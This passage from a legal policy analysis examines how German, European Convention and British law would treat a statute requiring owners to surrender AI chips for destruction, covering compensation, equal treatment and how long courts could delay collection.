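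The government could compare chips to the dangerous dogs, but a server in a locked room is not dangerous in the same way. Under the 2016 judgment, when the state removes property without acquiring it, it is also especially important whether the owner is responsible for the danger. A lab that bought 24 H100s legally has done nothing to lose its claim to compensation, whereas a smuggler's claim would be weak. Under German law, farmers already receive market value for many animals that officials kill to control disease, up to a cap of €4,000 for cattle. A chip statute could compensate owners in the same way, and lawmakers would not have to decide whether shredding chips is an expropriation.

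The requirement of equal treatment could cause more trouble. If one cloud company could run its chips under monitoring until they wore out while another had to destroy the same model, the second could argue, as Vattenfall did, that it was treated worse than its competitors. The statute would need to justify the difference with a reason connected to the treaty, such as inspectors being unable to monitor the second company's building.

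The judgment favors the government on whether the law is needed. The companies objected that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. The court answered that when a technology has a very small chance of causing enormous harm, Parliament may respond to a change in public tolerance of that risk, provided that weighty public interests support the law. A German government could defend limits on AI chips in much the same way.

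The companies claimed about €19 billion in compensation, according to Clean Energy Wire (2016), which cited a German newspaper. The court gave Parliament until June 30, 2018, to fix the law, but Parliament's amendment was dated July 10, 2018. Vattenfall and two plant operators then challenged both the amendment's content and the missed deadline. The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) ruled that the amendment had never taken effect, because it depended on a form of approval that the European Commission had not given. In 2021, ten years after the original law, the government settled with the four energy companies for about €2.4 billion.

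No reactor reopened as a result of this, and the 2016 judgment left the closing dates in force while Parliament worked on the compensation. The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) also left in force a law that had made developers' work on offshore wind farms worthless, and gave Parliament one year to add a compensation rule. If shredding counts as a limit on property, a mistake about compensation may therefore cost Germany money without stopping the program, but if it counts as an expropriation, the same mistake could invalidate the statute. A drafter cannot be sure which rule will apply and should meet the stricter one.

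Public bodies generally cannot invoke Article 14, so a state university with 24 H100s would probably have to rely on academic freedom instead. The court let Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owned, bring its complaint, but called this an exception based on the Basic Law's openness to European law. A company owned by a government outside the European Union might not get the same treatment.

Germany's statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention offers little help with compensation because it deals with licenses, declarations and inspections, and does not require businesses to hand over lawful property. It is a better model for timing. Germany enacted it in August 1994, more than two and a half years before the convention took effect, while the United States enacted its own statute 540 days after that date.

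### The European Convention's fair balance

Germany and the United Kingdom are also parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 1 of its first protocol entitles every person and company to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. A state may take property in the public interest under conditions set by law, and may control how owners use it. The article does not mention compensation.

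Since *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the state struck a fair balance between the community's interest and the owner's rights. A state that takes property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value will normally fail this test, but the European Convention on Human Rights does not guarantee full market value.

Two British cases from 1986 show how much freedom governments have in setting the price. In *James v. United Kingdom*, the trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate had lost about 80 houses in central London under a law that let tenants with long leases buy them. Under one of the law's formulas, the tenant paid for the land but not the building. The court upheld the law unanimously, saying it would accept Parliament's view of the public interest unless that view was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

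*Lithgow v. United Kingdom* is closer to a national chip program. Britain nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 but valued their shares over the six months ending on February 28, 1974, the day of the election that brought the Labour Party to power. The owners complained that some companies had grown since then and that inflation had reduced the value of the payments. The court accepted the early dates because they kept the threat of nationalization from distorting the price. A chip statute that used average prices from before the treaty negotiations would serve the same purpose. Since chips lose value quickly, an early date would usually help their owners.

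A state can take property without compensation only in exceptional circumstances. *Expropriation without Compensation* (2005) examines the dispute over a German law that, after reunification, took land from the heirs of East German farmers who had received it in a postwar land reform. In *Jahn v. Germany* (2005), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted the lack of compensation because of the unique conditions of reunification. A government could argue that preventing an AI catastrophe is just as exceptional, but that argument would be risky if the state could easily afford to pay.

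The Convention treats destruction somewhat as German law does. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights treated the destruction of a publisher's books as a control of use, because a British court had already found them obscene. Lawfully bought chips are harder to describe as illicit goods. Even if the court applied the rule on control of use, it would look for a fair balance.

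Foreign owners may have a stronger claim to compensation. The Convention refers to "the general principles of international law", and the court held in *James* and *Lithgow* that these protect only foreigners. An American company that directly owned servers in London could argue for faster or fuller payment than a British competitor would get.

### The United Kingdom: a court cannot strike down the Act

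In the United Kingdom, Parliament is sovereign, so no court can declare an Act of Parliament invalid. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges must read legislation in line with the European Convention on Human Rights as far as possible. If they cannot, the higher courts may issue a declaration of incompatibility, stating that the Act violates a Convention right. The Act stays in force, and officials may continue to apply it. Ministers usually respond by changing the law, though they are not required to.

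If the chip statute says a minister "may" order removal, a judge can quash an order that upsets the fair balance. But if it says the minister "must" order the removal of every cluster above the threshold, the Human Rights Act protects the minister who obeys. Judges can also quash regulations made under the statute more easily than the statute itself. A British drafter should therefore put the duty to surrender chips, the deadline and the price rule in the Act.

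Parliament once used its sovereignty to cancel a compensation claim that had succeeded in court. In 1942 British forces destroyed Burmah Oil's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The company and its affiliates claimed more than £31 million. In *Burmah Oil Co. v. Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held 3–2 that the government had to pay for property it had deliberately destroyed. Before any court had fixed the amount, Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation for such wartime destruction, including in cases already under way.

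The same step would be much riskier now. In *Pressos Compania Naviera v. Belgium* (1995), the Strasbourg court ruled against Belgium for retroactively canceling shipowners' claims over accidents caused by negligent pilots. A British statute that canceled chip owners' claims would remain valid at home, but the United Kingdom could lose in Strasbourg and have to pay. Owners who remembered Burmah Oil might also put less trust in a promise of later payment, which is another reason to pay part of the price when the chips are collected.

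### Two British models for collecting property

The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives British ministers clearer powers over objects than the American act of 1998 does. If the Secretary of State suspects that an object is a chemical weapon, officials with proper authority can enter the premises and remove it, or immobilize it if removal is impractical. Before destroying it, the government normally has to notify people with an interest in it and give them a chance to object. Other sections cover equipment and buildings for making such weapons.

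The separate steps of removing, immobilizing and destroying would suit chips, but the compensation rule would not. It covers only a person who lost an interest in a destroyed object and never received the required notice. The High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, may then award what it considers just, but must award nothing if the government would have destroyed the object anyway. That is reasonable for a suspected weapon, but a business that surrendered lawful servers after receiving the required notice would get nothing.

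Britain's 1997 handgun ban is a better model for payment. Parliament banned almost all privately owned handguns after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in March 1996. Owners had to hand in larger-caliber handguns between July 1 and September 30, 1997, and .22-caliber pistols during a month early in 1998. They could choose a flat payment, a listed price for the model or an individual valuation. The government collected about 162,000 handguns and paid roughly £90 million.

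A chip statute could offer the same choice, similar to the price list and arbitration suggested for American owners. The three-month window for larger handguns would fit within the treaty's 120 days, although a rack of servers is much harder to hand in than a pistol.

The scheme paid for guns and equipment, but not for lost business. In *Denimark Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by gun dealers, partly because the Convention does not protect income that a business expects to earn. A cloud company that lost its customers along with its chips would face the same difficulty. It might have a stronger claim in the United States, where *Kimball Laundry* allowed compensation for lost customers in a temporary taking.

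### The same surrender order in each system

The remaining question is how long a court could keep the 24 H100s in the company's building. As in the American example, officials issue the order on day 40 and plan to collect the chips on day 60.

In Germany an owner can suspend most administrative orders by filing an objection on time. The suspension lasts until the dispute ends, and an ordinary case in the administrative courts often takes more than a year. To enforce an order immediately, officials must give written reasons unless the chip statute removes this automatic suspension. The owner can then ask a court to restore the suspension. Judges weigh the owner's chance of winning against the urgency of the order. They usually decide within weeks and can block enforcement in the meantime.

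Only the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down the statute itself, even if the German judge thinks it is unconstitutional. This resembles exclusive review in the United States, but the German judge can still protect the owner in the meantime. The constitutional court can also suspend a statute for up to six months at a time, though it rarely does.

A British judge can pause an order while considering whether the minister followed the Act. That would help a company whose chips the Act did not cover, but not one whose only complaint was that Parliament had set the price too low. The Strasbourg court is slower. Owners must normally finish their case in the national courts before applying, and *Lithgow* ended nine years after the nationalization. The court can request urgent interim measures, but it mostly reserves them for threats to life or physical safety.

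| System | Does filing a case stop the pickup? | When the chips might leave |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ordinary review | Only if a judge grants an injunction | Day 128 in the earlier calendar |
| United States, one court that may not suspend the order | No | Day 60 |
| Germany, ordinary rules | Yes, automatically | More than a year later |
| Germany, with immediate enforcement | Only if a court restores the suspension | Day 60 to about day 100, or much later if the price rule is defective |
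| United Kingdom | Only if a judge grants interim relief | Day 60, or some weeks later if coverage is in dispute |
| European Court of Human Rights | Almost never | No effect on the date |

The German and British dates are rough estimates, since neither country has tried anything like this. They also cover only moving the chips, not destroying them. In the 2013 lignite case, the German court required judicial protection to come while the outcome was still open, and review after the chips had been shredded would not meet that standard. German officials should therefore store disputed chips until the courts have finished, even if the treaty allows them to destroy the chips sooner.
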